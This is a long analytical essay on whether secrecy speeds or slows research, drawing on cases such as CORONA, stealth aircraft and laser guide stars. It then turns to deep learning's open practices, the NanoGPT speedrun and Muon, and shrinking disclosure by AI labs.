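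Joseph and Poznansky's model explains well how secrecy can get research started, but it doesn't show that secret research goes faster. It assumes that a secret pilot is as informative as an open one, so it leaves out duplicated work, uncaught errors and most of the other harms of secrecy. It also concerns secrets kept from a boss, so it gives no reason to keep two research teams from talking to each other. Joseph and Poznansky expect that even secretive agencies may share a project more widely after the early tests.

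Joseph and Poznansky consider the danger that a researcher working in secret could fake the results. To avoid this, the manager has to pick someone who cares little about trouble during the tests but a great deal about the harm a bad product could do. They call such people "unscrupulous patriots".

### A spy satellite and a search for mind control

America's first reconnaissance satellite, CORONA, grew out of an Air Force project. The project was already secret from the public, but its staff reported to Congress, and Air Force Secretary Donald Quarles would not let anyone build even a mock-up without his approval. Quarles, who was under pressure to cut spending, refused to pay for serious development. Nobody had yet put a satellite into orbit, and President Eisenhower had promised to keep space peaceful.

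Colonel Frederic Oder, who worked on the project, proposed a way around him. The Air Force would announce that it was cancelling the spy satellite and building a scientific one, while the CIA restarted the real project in secret. The CIA's director could spend money without explaining what it was for. Eisenhower agreed, apparently in a note on the back of an envelope.

About a dozen missions failed before a capsule of film came back from orbit in August 1960, with pictures of more Soviet territory than all the earlier U-2 spy plane flights had covered. A project that had to explain each failure in public might not have lasted that long.

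However, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, after Quarles had refused the money but before Eisenhower approved the CIA version. Sputnik proved that satellites could work and made them seem urgent, so the Air Force might well have changed its mind too. Joseph and Poznansky treat the period after Sputnik as a separate case. Because the original project was already classified, CORONA is better evidence for protected funding and light supervision than for secrecy itself.

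The CIA's MKULTRA programme had the same kind of protection. In the early 1950s American officials believed that the Soviet Union and China had learned to control people's minds. In April 1953 Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, put the chemist Sidney Gottlieb in charge of finding out how, with $300,000 exempt from the usual financial controls. Gottlieb's team secretly gave people LSD without their consent. One of them, an army employee named Frank Olson, later died in a fall from a hotel window. Dulles wrote Gottlieb a critical letter but did not formally reprimand him or stop the experiments.

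After nearly a decade, Gottlieb concluded that the drugs were too unpredictable to be useful. Joseph and Poznansky count this in their theory's favor, since an unscrupulous patriot should admit when an idea has failed. But he took a long time to reach that conclusion. A Senate committee later thought the CIA might have ended the project in 1957 if anyone had told its inspector general about it. Gottlieb destroyed the program's files, so historians cannot tell when the evidence became clear.

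Joseph and Poznansky predict that secret agencies will reject more of their ideas after testing than open ones do, but that their few successes will be unusually important. CORONA and MKULTRA fit that prediction. MKULTRA also exposes a gap in the model. Harm to other people matters in the model only if it troubles the researcher and the manager or gets them into trouble, so a project can be worthwhile for both of them even if it is terrible for everyone else.

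### Stealth aircraft

Stealth aircraft, which reflect very little radar back to its source, are probably the best example of a secret project that moved quickly. Their design drew partly on open science. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a method for calculating how waves scatter from the edges of an object, which the US Air Force had translated. Denys Overholser, an engineer at Skunk Works, Lockheed's small division for secret aircraft, used the method in a computer program that predicted how much radar a shape would reflect. Ben Rich, who ran the division, tells the story in his memoir *Skunk Works* (1994).

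In 1976 Lockheed and Northrop each tested a full-size model of a stealth aircraft on a pole at a radar range, and Lockheed's reflected less radar energy. Lockheed's test aircraft, Have Blue, flew in December 1977, about 20 months after the company won the contract to build it. The F-117 attack plane that followed entered service in 1983, five years before the US government admitted it existed. No other country had a stealth fighter in service until China's J-20, in about 2017.

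Secrecy helped protect this lead, because other countries did not know what to copy or defend against. It is harder to say whether secrecy made the work faster. The Skunk Works was also small, experienced and free of much routine reporting, which may also explain its speed, and no company tried to build a stealth aircraft in the open for comparison. Lockheed also benefited from being able to read Ufimtsev's work while keeping its own secret.

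### Artificial stars

Telescopes allow a better comparison, because astronomers worked openly on a problem that the American military was already solving in secret. Moving air blurs a telescope's view of the sky. A system called adaptive optics can remove much of the blur with a mirror that changes shape hundreds of times a second, but it needs a bright star close to the target to measure the distortion. At visible wavelengths, natural stars allow full correction in less than 1 percent of the sky. The solution is to shine a laser upwards and use its glow as an artificial star, called a laser guide star. The military wanted sharp pictures of satellites, and laser weapons whose beams would stay focused as they passed through the air.

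The dates below come from the American Institute of Physics' *Making Stars to See Stars* (1992). The sodium layer, a band of sodium atoms about 90 kilometers up, glows when a laser of the right color hits it.

| Step | Secret side | Open side | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing a laser guide star | 1981 | 1985 | About 4 years |
| Making one in the sodium layer | December 1984 | January 1987 | About 2 years |
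| Measuring distortion with one | 1983 | Not by May 1991 | More than 7 years |
| Correcting an image with one | August 1988 | Not by May 1991 | At least 2¾ years |

The last two leads are minimums, because the government ended the race by declassifying much of the work in May 1991. Robert Fugate, who had led the Air Force's experiments, announced the results to astronomers in Seattle that month. Duffner, an Air Force historian, writes in *Revolutionary Imaging* that nearly 400 people crowded in to hear that the technique worked.

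Money explains much of the military's lead. The Pentagon began paying for experiments in 1982, within a year of the first proposal. Laird Thompson and Chet Gardner made the first sodium guide star in unclassified research, but Thompson then went two years without funding. Astronomers outside the classified program did well where they had steady support. A European group that used natural stars had a working adaptive optics system by October 1989 and used it regularly on a large telescope in Chile from April 1990.

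Secrecy clearly held back the astronomers, and it did not obviously help the military researchers solve the problem. Some scientists who heard about the sodium idea at a secret meeting in 1982 said they were sorry they couldn't tell astronomers about it. By the late 1980s, researchers doing unclassified work were unknowingly repeating secret experiments, which was one reason the secret work was declassified. Fugate said that people wanted to stop taxpayers from paying for the same research twice.

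Secrecy probably delayed astronomers' use of laser guide stars by a few years, less than engineering and money problems did. After the announcement, the European Southern Observatory gave its own laser guide star work a higher priority because it now knew that the technique worked. But according to SpaceNews' *A major milestone in astronomical history*, the Keck Observatory in Hawaii did not expect to offer its laser guide star to all its astronomers until 2005, 14 years after the secret came out. Suitable lasers were hard to build, and large systems were expensive.

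### An aircraft that nobody could check

In the late 1980s the US Navy's most important aircraft project was the A-12, a stealthy attack plane for aircraft carriers. (An earlier A-12, a spy plane that Lockheed built for the CIA, was a success. The CIA's *The Oxcart Story* describes its development as profoundly secret.) The Navy's A-12 was a special access program from the start, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991). General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas won the contract in January 1988 and agreed to make the first flight in June 1990.

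The Navy cancelled the plane in January 1991, before it had ever flown, after Defense Secretary Dick Cheney refused to rescue the project. The project was at least $1 billion over budget and 18 months late, and the plane was 8,000 pounds overweight. The government had spent almost $2.7 billion on the contract, according to *Naval Aviation* (1991), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991) lists excessive secrecy as one of four causes of the project's failure. People on the project abandoned the standard reports, shared information by word of mouth, and kept away officials who worked for Defense Secretary Cheney and the Navy Secretary. In March 1990 the Pentagon brought in Gary Christle, an independent cost analyst. One day later, after seeing the classified data, he concluded that the project was $1 billion over budget and a year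 behind schedule.

Secrecy surely helped to hide the problem, since an outsider could find it in a day, and it reduced the number of people who could have insisted on an answer. But optimism and fear of bad news did at least as much damage. Christle's boss ignored the warning, as other managers had ignored earlier ones. A Navy analyst had predicted an overrun in March 1989, and the Pentagon comptroller's office warned that October that the project was two years late. Cheney attended two briefings that mentioned the $1 billion, but his staff kept assuring him that they had the project under control, so he told Congress that it was in good shape. A Navy inquiry concluded that the existing controls could have revealed the problems if people had used them properly.

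The A-12 also suffered because its builders did not share what they knew. General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas were on competing teams for an Air Force fighter, and a Pentagon analyst said they held back technology that would have helped. According to 19FortyFive, the companies later argued in court that the government had not given them enough of what it knew about stealth. The courts never settled whether this was true, because the evidence was secret. If the companies were right, the A-12's designers struggled with problems that engineers in another compartment had already solved.

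### A weapon with ambiguous tests

The A-12's managers could have known that it was failing, but with the X-ray laser, even the scientists disagreed about what their results meant. In the early 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California was trying to build a weapon that would use a nuclear explosion to power X-ray beams and destroy missiles in flight. Edward Teller promoted the idea in Washington, and in December 1983 he told President Reagan's science adviser that the work was entering its engineering phase.

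Roy Woodruff, who ran the laboratory's weapons programme, thought this was badly exaggerated. He wrote a letter correcting it, but the laboratory's director would not let him send it, and he resigned from his post in 1985. The journalist William Broad describes the dispute in *Teller's War* (1992).

The underground tests were expensive and hard to interpret. Researchers used beryllium mirrors to help measure the beam's brightness. Physicists at Los Alamos, the rival weapons laboratory, found that the mirrors could glow in the blast and make the beam look brighter than it was. In 1987 an American Physical Society panel, drawing partly on classified evidence, concluded that scientists still had to confirm much of the basic physics before anyone could judge the weapon. The government gave up on the weapon in the early 1990s.

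Some critics had full access and found the errors despite the secrecy, but secrecy stopped them from settling the argument. Woodruff could not publish the evidence, and most physicists could not see it. Teller's reputation therefore counted for more than it would have in an open debate, which is the danger Arthur Kantrowitz described.

Open science also produces false claims, but they tend to be corrected sooner. In March 1989 two chemists in Utah claimed they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature in a simple glass cell. Laboratories around the world tried to repeat the experiment, and within months most physicists had rejected the claim. The comparison is a bit unfair to Livermore, because few laboratories could have repeated its nuclear tests even if it had published everything.

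### Hiding that a programme exists

Staff in a covert programme find it harder to learn from each other because the programme has to hide its existence, whereas Livermore did not have to hide that it designed nuclear weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, interviewed former participants in the Soviet and American biological weapons programmes. In the article *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she argues that problems with know-how and organization have held back states and terrorist groups, and that concealment makes these problems worse by restricting the spread of knowledge.

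Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) argues that a programme's pace depends on how well its people create knowledge and pass it on. Much of that knowledge is tacit and spreads through personal contact, which managers have to limit when they are trying to avoid detection.

In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of one book, Lynn Eden summarizes how secrecy, rigid planning, shortages and political interference led Soviet staff to concentrate on following the "correct" procedures, and sometimes to fake results. Scientists who cannot see the rest of a project can still prove that they followed the official steps, whether or not those steps worked.

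Secrecy was only one of the problems, however. The American programme, which ended when the United States gave up biological weapons, suffered from poor coordination, repeated reorganizations and low priority. The Soviet programme still produced weapons on a large scale, so a government willing to spend enough can get results from a badly organized secret programme, though they cost more than they should.

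### The paperwork

Even a well-run secret programme has to keep track of its secrets. In *Accounting for Secrets* (2013), the economic historian Mark Harrison measured this burden at the Lithuanian branch of the KGB, the Soviet state security service. The Hoover Institution at Stanford University has copies of many of the branch's records and a catalogue that describes each file. Harrison used key words in the descriptions to sort the files by purpose.

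Of about 1,000 management files from 1954 to 1982, 34 percent were used to track secret documents, with logs, inventories and certificates of destruction. No other activity that Harrison could identify accounted for as many files. One reason is that these records were also secret, so clerks had to keep records of them too.

KGB officers did not necessarily spend a third of their time on secrecy, because some files take far more work than others. The figure may also be too low, because officials seem to have burned most of the logs of incoming and outgoing mail. Secrecy would presumably take up a smaller share of a scientist's time, because paperwork is a police office's main product but not a laboratory's.

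For comparison, Harrison calculates that in 2010 the US Departments of Defense, State and Justice spent about 3.1 percent as much on protecting classified information as on their relevant staff and activities. The tenfold difference is only a rough indication, because one figure measures money and the other measures files, and they come from different periods. But the burden plausibly depends heavily on the rules, since an agency that does not classify its own inventories avoids a lot of work.

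People also waste time when they are afraid of breaking the rules. *Costing secrecy* (Harrison, 2015) describes a 1947 Soviet law that set long prison terms for revealing secrets by accident. The locations of labor camps were secret, so a camp commander who told a supplier where to deliver food was breaking the law. Some people who had to follow the new rules lacked the clearance to read them. Commanders tried to pass responsibility to their superiors, and officials in Moscow discussed solutions for years without approving one. Penalties in a modern laboratory are much milder, but a researcher who isn't sure whether a question is allowed may still decide not to ask it.

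### What the successes had in common

The successful projects had clear tests. CORONA's film either came back with pictures or didn't, engineers could measure each aircraft model's radar reflection on a test range, and anyone could see whether a blurred star had become sharp. MKULTRA and the X-ray laser also had money and powerful protectors, but their results were ambiguous, so the protection mainly kept them going. Protected funding helps good ideas survive early failures, but without a clear test it helps bad ideas survive too.

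A project's size and how much its parts depend on each other seem to matter too. Have Blue and the A-12 were both highly secret stealth projects, but one small division of one company designed Have Blue. The A-12 needed two rival companies to make sections in Texas and Missouri and assemble them in Oklahoma, so a late or badly designed part delayed everyone. The A-12 was also a more ambitious aircraft with an unrealistic schedule and a fixed-price contract, so secrecy cannot explain the whole difference. The GCHQ group that discovered public-key encryption fits the pattern because it was small. The Manhattan Project is an exception on size, though few projects have had a clearer test of success.

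All of these projects are famous, so they are a poor basis for conclusions about secret research in general. Governments like to declassify their successes, and investigators expose scandals, but secret projects that came to nothing usually stay classified. Suppose an agency ran 100 projects, of which five were successes, five were scandals and 90 came to nothing. A historian who had heard of only the first ten would think that half of the agency's projects succeeded, when only 5 percent did. For the same reason, two well-known cases cannot show whether Joseph and Poznansky are right that secret agencies reject more of their ideas.

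Knowing how a project ended also makes it easier to call its tests clear. During CORONA's string of failures, a skeptic could have said the results clearly showed that the satellite did not work. A fairer study would start with an agency's complete list of old projects and have someone rate each team's size and the clarity of its tests before looking up what happened.

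## What does deep learning need from the open world?

Most of the secret projects that went well had a clear test of success. Deep learning has something similar, because researchers can score every model they train. In that respect it should suit a secret programme. But deep learning developed in public, and its researchers built their working habits around rerunning and changing each other's experiments.

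### Shared data, shared code and a common score

In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the Stanford statistician Donoho (2023) credits the field's speed to three practices that became easy at about the same time. Researchers share their data, and they share their code in a form that lets a stranger rerun the whole experiment. They also compete in public contests, where everyone works on the same dataset and a leaderboard ranks entries by a single number. Donoho calls the combination "frictionless reproducibility". Somebody who hears about a result can be running the same experiment, or a modified one, "within minutes or even seconds".

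Older computational research was much harder to reproduce. A paper described the method and perhaps came with some of the code, and readers had to guess the missing steps. They often got stuck, so experienced researchers learned to distrust other people's results.

Donoho argues that a field moves noticeably more slowly if it lacks any of the three practices. Without a contest, researchers have no agreed problem to compete on. Without shared data, as is usual in clinical medicine, they can't build directly on each other's results. Without shared code, they can see who won but not how. Netflix ran a $1 million contest without shared code, and the Pentagon, which paid for many of the early contests in speech and face recognition, let some contestants keep their methods confidential.

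A secret programme could adopt all three practices among its own staff if its director loosened internal secrecy. Strict compartments would put each group back in the position of a Netflix contestant. But even a very open director could not bring in as many contributors as the open world has. Donoho thinks AI would have progressed much more slowly without these practices, partly because far fewer people could have contributed.

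He doesn't measure how much the practices helped. By his rough estimate, the world's computing capacity has grown about 10,000-fold since smartphones arrived, and companies have spent billions of dollars on deep learning. Those two things alone could explain a lot of the progress.

### An idea's first two weeks

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun shows how the cycle works. Contestants train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips, and the fastest to reach a fixed level of accuracy holds the record. At that level, the model is about as unsure of the next word (or piece of a word) as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely ones. Jordan (2024) publishes the records and the code in *Modded-NanoGPT*.

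In 2024 a researcher named Jeremy Bernstein sent Keller Jordan, who runs the contest, the draft of a paper on the mathematics of training. Jordan's group tried out several versions of an idea in it, and ended up with an optimizer called Muon. An optimizer is the part of the training code that decides how to change the weights after each batch of mistakes. The record then fell quickly:

- On October 4, Jordan and Bernstein used Muon to cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9.
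- On October 11, Jordan and another contributor improved Muon and reached 22.3 minutes.
- On October 14, somebody known only by a username worked with Jordan to modernize the model's design, which brought the time down to 15.2 minutes.
- On October 18, Jordan spread Muon's extra calculations across the chips, then upgraded to a new version of PyTorch, a free library that the code uses. The time fell to 12.0 minutes.

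By early 2025, anyone with the right chips could repeat the current NanoGPT speedrun record by typing five commands. Preparing the software took about five minutes, and training took three. Contestants had to submit enough runs to show that their result wasn't luck. Between October 2024 and January 2025, a new record came every six days on average, but the pace was uneven. The last record before Muon stood for four months, and *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that after January the time stayed near three minutes until July 2025.

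In April, METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI can do, analyzed the contest's history up to March 2026. It counted 77 records by 36 contributors, who had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup. METR also sorted the records by the source of their ideas. Ideas taken straight from papers or libraries made training 6.7 times faster. Adaptations of existing work made it another 3.0 times faster, and the contestants' own inventions, including Muon, another 1.6 times. These figures multiply to roughly 31. If the inventions had worked equally well alone, they would have cut the 45 minutes only to about 28. The sorting involved many judgment calls, but the contestants clearly owed most of their progress to people outside the contest.

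Muon soon spread to much larger models. *MuonAll* (2025) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI adjusted Muon, trained a model with 16 billion weights, and released it with snapshots from partway through its training. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, used Muon for most parts of the model it describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It left out one of Moonshot's fixes because its own design already prevented the problem the fix addressed. DeepSeek could make that choice only because Moonshot had explained the fix's purpose.

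### How much do AI researchers share?

Most AI research is less tidy than the speedrun. A journal published Donoho's article with 16 responses. *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024) lists one of them, Lorena Barba's "The Path to Frictionless Reproducibility Is Still Under Construction".

In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI researchers share code and use open data. They used language models to analyze 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024, and checked a random sample of 160 by hand. Among papers that reported experiments, the share that released code and used open data rose from 11 percent to 64 percent, while the share that did neither fell from 29 percent to 4 percent. Several conferences introduced checklists to encourage sharing, the first in 2019,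 but sharing was already rising and the checklists did not detectably speed it up.

Coakley and colleagues also estimate that outsiders could reproduce 64 percent of the experimental papers from 2024, compared with 28 percent of those from 2014. This estimate is much shakier because it relies on an earlier attempt to reproduce just 22 papers, which succeeded for six of the seven that shared code and data and five of the 15 that shared only data. In 2024, 64 percent of papers shared both and 27 percent shared only data, so the estimate is 0.64 × 6/7 + 0.27 × 5/15 ≈ 0.64. (The two 64 percent figures match by coincidence.) With a sample of seven, the true success rate for papers that share both could easily be as low as 50 percent.

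The language models also checked only whether a paper mentioned a link to its code, not whether the code worked. Coakley and colleagues cite an older attempt to run the code from 601 computer science papers, which succeeded for only 48 percent. Still, a rise from 11 to 64 percent is too large to dismiss, and the number of papers grew tenfold over the same period. A secret programme therefore has far more usable material to read than it would have had ten years ago, although companies write a smaller share of it than they did around 2020.

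### What a secret programme can import

One-way access gives a secret programme four main kinds of material:

- Papers explain ideas and show which ones worked. They can arrive late, though. Many of the speedrun's improvements in 2025 existed only in its public code, because nobody had written them up elsewhere.
- Libraries turn other people's research into something a programme can simply install. PyTorch now includes Muon, and lets users choose between Jordan's version and Moonshot's. A programme that installs it gets the work of both groups, even if nobody there has read either paper.
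- Open weights are finished models that anyone can download. A programme can train one further on classified data and avoid paying for the initial training run. Snapshots like Moonshot's also show how a model changed as it learned.
- Benchmarks let a programme compare its models with public ones without telling anybody the result.

Code is often more useful than a description of it. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the code for one speedrun record and a description of the next improvement, then asked them to reproduce that improvement. The agents struggled even when the description was detailed. This is only weak evidence of how much descriptions leave out, because the models are now badly out of date and a good engineer would have done better.

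A more recent experiment gives some idea of how far imports can take an isolated team. In *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Prime Intellect had 18 AI models work on a version of the speedrun without internet access. The models had learned from the open literature during training but could not look up anything new or ask anyone for help. They started from code that needed 3,290 training steps, and the best human result was 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, reaching 2,726 steps after nearly nine days, which closed 82 percent of the gap.

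None of the models found a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect had also run an earlier experiment in which different models could see human records, and it found that those agents needed new records to keep improving. The results suggest that a well-stocked isolated team can get most of the way to what outsiders have already achieved, but has more trouble going further. However, AI agents aren't human researchers, and some of the models may have seen parts of the answer in training.

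### What it cannot get by reading

Records and papers mostly leave out the failures. In July, METR (2026) interviewed two of the speedrun's most active contributors, whose answers implied that each 1 percent improvement took about 16 hours of work. Most of that time went into ideas that did not work, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. An outsider who copies the winning code gets the successes without doing that work, but may then spend days on an idea that a contributor has already tried and abandoned.

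Even a full list of failures would be hard to use. As Prime Intellect points out, a failed experiment rules out an idea only in the exact form tested. Some of its AI models rejected good ideas because of bugs in their own code. Asking the person who ran the experiment what they did would help, but a cleared researcher often can't do that.

A secret programme receives fixes for the public libraries it uses, but nobody outside can report bugs in the code it wrote itself. However, dozens of people missed a bug in the speedrun's public code for months. The compiled program silently ignored a setting, and an AI agent eventually found the problem. An AI agent could hunt for bugs on an isolated network too.

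User feedback is harder to replace. In an example with invented numbers, a model makes a certain dangerous mistake once in every million conversations. On a commercial service with 100 million conversations a day, the mistake will occur about 100 times a day. On a classified system with 5,000 users, each holding ten conversations a day, it will occur about once every three weeks, and the user may not notice. A programme that starts from a commercial model inherits what the company learned from its users. The programme's own users are also better than the public at spotting mistakes in intelligence work, so the loss is greatest for general abilities such as coding.

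Finally, outsiders can't check the programme's claims. Deep learning results vary by chance from run to run, so it is easy to mistake a lucky run for progress. When METR let six AI models try to improve the speedrun, two of the older ones appeared to make gains, but these vanished when METR tested the final code again. A secret programme can retest its own results this way if its managers insist, but it has more trouble finding testers who have no stake in the outcome.

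### The bomb, cryptography and deep learning

Most of the differences between deep learning and the two best-known cases of secret research make isolation more damaging. The cryptography column describes GCHQ's work on public-key encryption.

| | Atomic bomb | Cryptography | Deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge already open at the start | Fission, and evidence that a chain reaction was possible | The mathematics of prime numbers, but very little about modern codes | Most of the basic methods, often with code and data |
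| Team size | About one in every thousand Americans at the peak | Three people made the main discoveries | One or a few people for a new method, hundreds or more for a frontier model |
| Cost and speed of an experiment | Weeks for a simulation, and years of factory work before a full test | Pencil and paper, sometimes half an hour | Minutes and perhaps a dollar for a tiny model, months and many millions of dollars for a frontier model |
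| How clearly success shows | Unmistakably, but only at the end | A method obviously works, but may not be secure | A score shows it quickly, but predicts real usefulness poorly |
| Main source of feedback | Measurements and colleagues | People trying to break the code | Test scores, other researchers and users |
| Size of the open rival effort | None | Almost nobody before the mid-1970s | About 12,000 papers in 2024 at five conferences alone |

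The last row probably matters most. GCHQ had hardly any outsiders to learn from in 1973, but a secret AI programme that ignored outsiders would miss the work of most people in its field.

Cheap small experiments help both a secret team and its rivals. An H100 rents for a few dollars an hour, so a speedrun attempt can cost less than a cup of coffee. At that price, thousands of outsiders can run these experiments too, which would not have been possible with uranium.

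### Why trials count for more than theory

Cocks could work out his method in his head because he could tell from the mathematics that it would work. Physicists could calculate a good deal about a bomb before they had any plutonium. Deep learning researchers have much less theory to guide them and usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea is any good. In 2024, 94 percent of the papers at the five conferences reported experiments.

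Muon is a good example. At each training step, it evens out the proposed changes to a block of weights so that a few strong directions don't dominate the rest. The exact version would give every direction a strength of 1. Jordan's group found by experiment that strengths between about 0.68 and 1.13 worked nearly as well, and that allowing this range made the calculation faster. During Prime Intellect's experiment, an AI model called Kimi K3 worked out new constants for Muon that were cleaner in theory, but training went worse with them.

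Improvements also interact in ways nobody can predict. Claude Fable 5 found pairs of changes that were harmful individually but helped together. Claude Opus 5 retuned a setting after other parts of the code had changed and got a new record. A team with 50 possible changes can test each one alone in 50 experiments, but there are 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 possible groups of three, so it has to guess which combinations are worth trying.

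This is why it helps to have many people with different hunches, and why a director would struggle to divide the ideas among compartments in advance. More computing power would let an isolated team run more trials, but someone would still have to choose which ones to run.

### The case that isolation costs little

Some people would reply that the speedrun is a toy, and that the frontier depends on a few teams who know how to train enormous models. These teams never published much of their engineering knowledge. Universities don't have it, so a secret programme would lose little by being cut off from them. Donoho describes a version of this view, that only big companies can afford the scale modern AI requires. He rejects it, but concedes that it contains a "kernel of truth".

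The speedrun model has 124 million weights, while the largest models have a trillion or more. METR cites research showing that the biggest gains in efficiency came from ideas whose benefits grow with scale, and small experiments can easily understate those benefits. Jordan agrees that some of the speedrun's tricks probably won't work in large models. Confirming an improvement at the frontier can take millions of dollars of computation, so few academics can contribute at that stage.

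Muon's later history gives this view some support. *Dion3* (2026), a paper about a related method that needs less computation, attributes Moonshot's success with Muon on very large models to several details that happened to fit together. Older versions of two libraries happened to store the model's data in a way that suited Muon. Moonshot's model consisted mostly of small matrices, which kept the extra calculations manageable, and the company's way of dividing work between chips also suited Muon. Someone who knew only the original idea could have tried it on a different setup and concluded that it was too slow.

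But the idea for Muon came from outside Moonshot, from a draft paper and a hobbyists' contest, and reached frontier-scale models within about a year. This shows that even a team with excellent engineers can gain a lot from people who have only eight chips. It is a single example, famous because it succeeded, so we can't tell from it how often frontier teams depend on outsiders. Moonshot's engineering was also partly open, since both libraries were public and outsiders could later explain why the method had worked.

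The argument also raises a problem for a new secret programme. If the most important engineering knowledge was never public, the programme can't get it by reading and has to hire people who already have it. Once it has a strong team, losing touch with universities might do it little harm for a year or two. Losing touch with the frontier labs would probably do more harm, because that is where people keep learning how to train the largest models.

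## How much can a secret programme still learn now that frontier labs publish less?

For years, a secret programme could have followed the frontier labs by reading their papers. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, the mix of its training data and many of the training settings. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted all of these, citing competition and safety.

*Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) compared companies by their papers, citations, training runs and new methods, and found that Google, OpenAI and Meta had developed a large fraction of the innovations behind language models. When companies like these stop explaining their methods, readers lose far more than the number of missing papers suggests.

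### What the labs hold back

Big technology companies used to recruit academics partly by promising to let them keep publishing, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*. After ChatGPT came out, the top AI firms began asking employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers.

Google DeepMind was slower than OpenAI to restrict publication. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had toughened its internal reviews and put a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (cited in Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). Researchers found it harder to publish work that might expose weaknesses in a product or reveal a commercially valuable technique. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and to contributing to the wider research community.

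A six-month embargo is short by government standards, since the US classifies information for ten years by default. In the long run, a delay also harms readers less than permanent secrecy does. Suppose the labs make one useful improvement a month. If they publish each one six months late, a programme that only reads their papers is always six improvements behind. If they publish three quarters of them immediately and never reveal the rest, the programme is three behind after a year and 15 behind after five years, unless it finds the missing ones itself. So the embargo probably matters less than the papers DeepMind's reviewers now block altogether.

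Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies out of 100 for what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The two averages aren't strictly comparable because the researchers changed some questions and added companies, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) also describes an industry that is withholding key information.

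Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and how people use their models. They still publish a good deal about what their models can do and how they fail, often in documents called system cards, released with the models. A secret programme can therefore learn quite a lot about a new model's abilities and failures, but not how to make the model.

The evidence from conference papers is less clear. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, checked about 50,000 papers from ten AI conferences for acknowledgements of industry funding. The share with such acknowledgements rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas warn that the fall may not mean companies were doing less research, because some had started publishing elsewhere. OpenAI and Mistral, for example, publish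 mostly through their own channels. The data also end in 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared, so they don't show what has happened since.

### Researchers who move to industry

Two studies from 2026 measured how much less researchers publish after they join a company. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the papers of 42,000 AI researchers to US census records of their jobs and pay from 2001 to 2021. Between 2001 and 2019, the share of these researchers who worked in industry rose from 48 to 68 percent, while industry's share of AI papers rose only from 27 to 32 percent. By those figures, the average academic wrote about two and a half times as many papers as the average industry researcher in 2001, and about four and a half times as many in 2019.

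Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left universities for industry with researchers of the same age and field who moved between universities, since people who leave universities may differ from those who stay. The two groups' output followed similar trends before the move. Three years afterwards, those who went to industry were writing about 65 percent fewer papers a year, relative to the other group, and receiving more than six times as many patents.

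Secrecy probably explains only part of this drop. Companies pay people to build products, and an engineer who spends a year making a service run faster may have nothing to publish even if none of the work is secret. Patents are public too, although readers tend to learn little from them. But all the moves took place by 2018, when big firms still encouraged publication, so the drop could well be larger now.

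*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) estimates how much published research is lost when researchers join large technology companies. The study followed 150,000 computer scientists through their conference papers and online career profiles, and compared those who joined Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta or Microsoft with those who took tenure-track university jobs. Five years later, the company group's output of AI papers had fallen by about 46 percent relative to the university group's. Across everyone who moved, that comes to about 1,050 fewer AI papers a year.

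That figure is rough, as Miserocchi and colleagues acknowledge. It is too high if researchers published unusually often to get hired, and too low if their output would otherwise have kept rising. Even if it is right, it is modest compared with the about 12,000 papers that the field's five leading conferences published in 2024.

The firms seem to select people who publish well. Miserocchi and colleagues studied about 18,000 authors who first submitted to a leading AI conference between 2017 and 2020. They compared authors whose papers were accepted with similar authors whose papers were rejected, accounting for the referees' scores. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six firms two to three years later by 4.5 to 6.7 percentage points.

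But researchers who joined a big firm became relatively more likely to write AI papers in the top tenth by citations, even though they wrote fewer papers overall. Up to 2023, when these data end, the firms seem to have published less routine work while continuing to publish influential work. By contrast, an embargo on strategic papers hardly changes the number of papers, but it holds back the ones a rival would most like to read. The 1,050 missing papers are therefore a poor guide to what a secret programme has lost since 2023, especially as the six firms do not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

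### Secrecy inside the labs

Some labs now keep secrets from their own staff. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company told people about a given improvement in training efficiency only if they needed to know. A fair number of employees could leak one of these secrets, but very few could leak all of them. Amodei compared the approach to that of intelligence agencies. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had used similar rules for a model code-named Strawberry. Staff had to check that a colleague was inside the project's "tent" before discussing it in shared offices.

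These rules are a form of compartmentalization, and they presumably have some of its usual drawbacks. An engineer excluded from a project can't point out that somebody tried the same thing last year. Outsiders can't easily tell how much this slows the labs, but the labs evidently think the protection is worth it.

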